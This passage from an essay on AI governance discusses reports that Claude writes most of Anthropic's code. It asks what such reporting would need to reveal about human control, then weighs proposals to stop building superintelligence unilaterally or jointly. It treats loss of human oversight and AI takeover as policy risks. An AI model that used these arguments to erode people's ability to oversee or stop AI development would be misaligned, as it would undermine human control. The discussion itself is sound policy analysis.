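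Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and reported in its share-offering documents that Claude made over 90% of contributions in September. If the true figures were close to those thresholds and measured the same thing, Claude wrote about four times as much code as people did in June and about nine times as much in September. A rise of ten percentage points would therefore have more than doubled the ratio of AI-written to human-written code. People who used to check the work by reading all of it would have found that much harder by the autumn.

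The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much control people have. People could choose every experiment and approve every release while Claude wrote 99% of the code, or they could approve whatever it suggested while it wrote 50%. A useful report would also have to state who proposed the experiments, how often people rejected a proposal, and whether the staff could carry on without the model. Companies might fear that rivals would learn their methods, but they could report to a government in confidence.

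A report also doesn't stop development by itself, so its value depends on whether a government would act on it and whether the company could still slow down by then. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next". A yearly report on that process could be badly out of date by the time officials read it.

### Not building superintelligence

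Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handing control to AI and isn't just as bad or worse. People disagree about whether a company should stop on its own or only if the others stop too.

The first course is called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". It holds that someone who believes an AI company is recklessly building a technology that could end the world should leave the company and warn the public. Alexander opposes making this the main strategy, though he supports a global pause, which *AI 2040* sets out. He wants to keep open a fallback called Plan C, in which careful companies build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before a less careful rival would overtake them.

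In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to be ahead of the bad side. The leaders' statements in November strengthen this objection, because if every company says it wants people to stay in charge, every company can cast itself as the careful one. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

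Alexander's side has a strong reply. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the most careful company is four months ahead. If it stops, a rival builds superintelligence four months later than the careful company would have. If it continues under Plan C, it can spend those four months working on safety with direct access to the system. Stopping is then better only if outsiders would use the delay better, or if stopping changes what others do.

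A careful company that stopped might lead governments to impose a pause. If there were a 5% chance of a ten-year pause, the average delay would rise from 4 months to 9.8 months (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 120). But in the other 95% of cases, the company would only have left the field to a less careful one. How someone judges this depends mostly on whether they think four months of safety work could be enough. Someone who thinks it almost certainly couldn't be would see little to lose by stopping.

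Stopping together avoids the problem, but it requires countries to agree and to check on each other for as long as the pause lasts. A joint pause may have more support inside the industry than the companies' behaviour suggests. According to Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop alone. Such a person can work at an AI company and sincerely support a law that would halt its work.

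A ban on superintelligence would also not address Ball's original worry. A government could replace its soldiers, tax officials and police with systems short of superintelligence that do those jobs about as well as people and more cheaply, and a ban could allow companies to build all of them.
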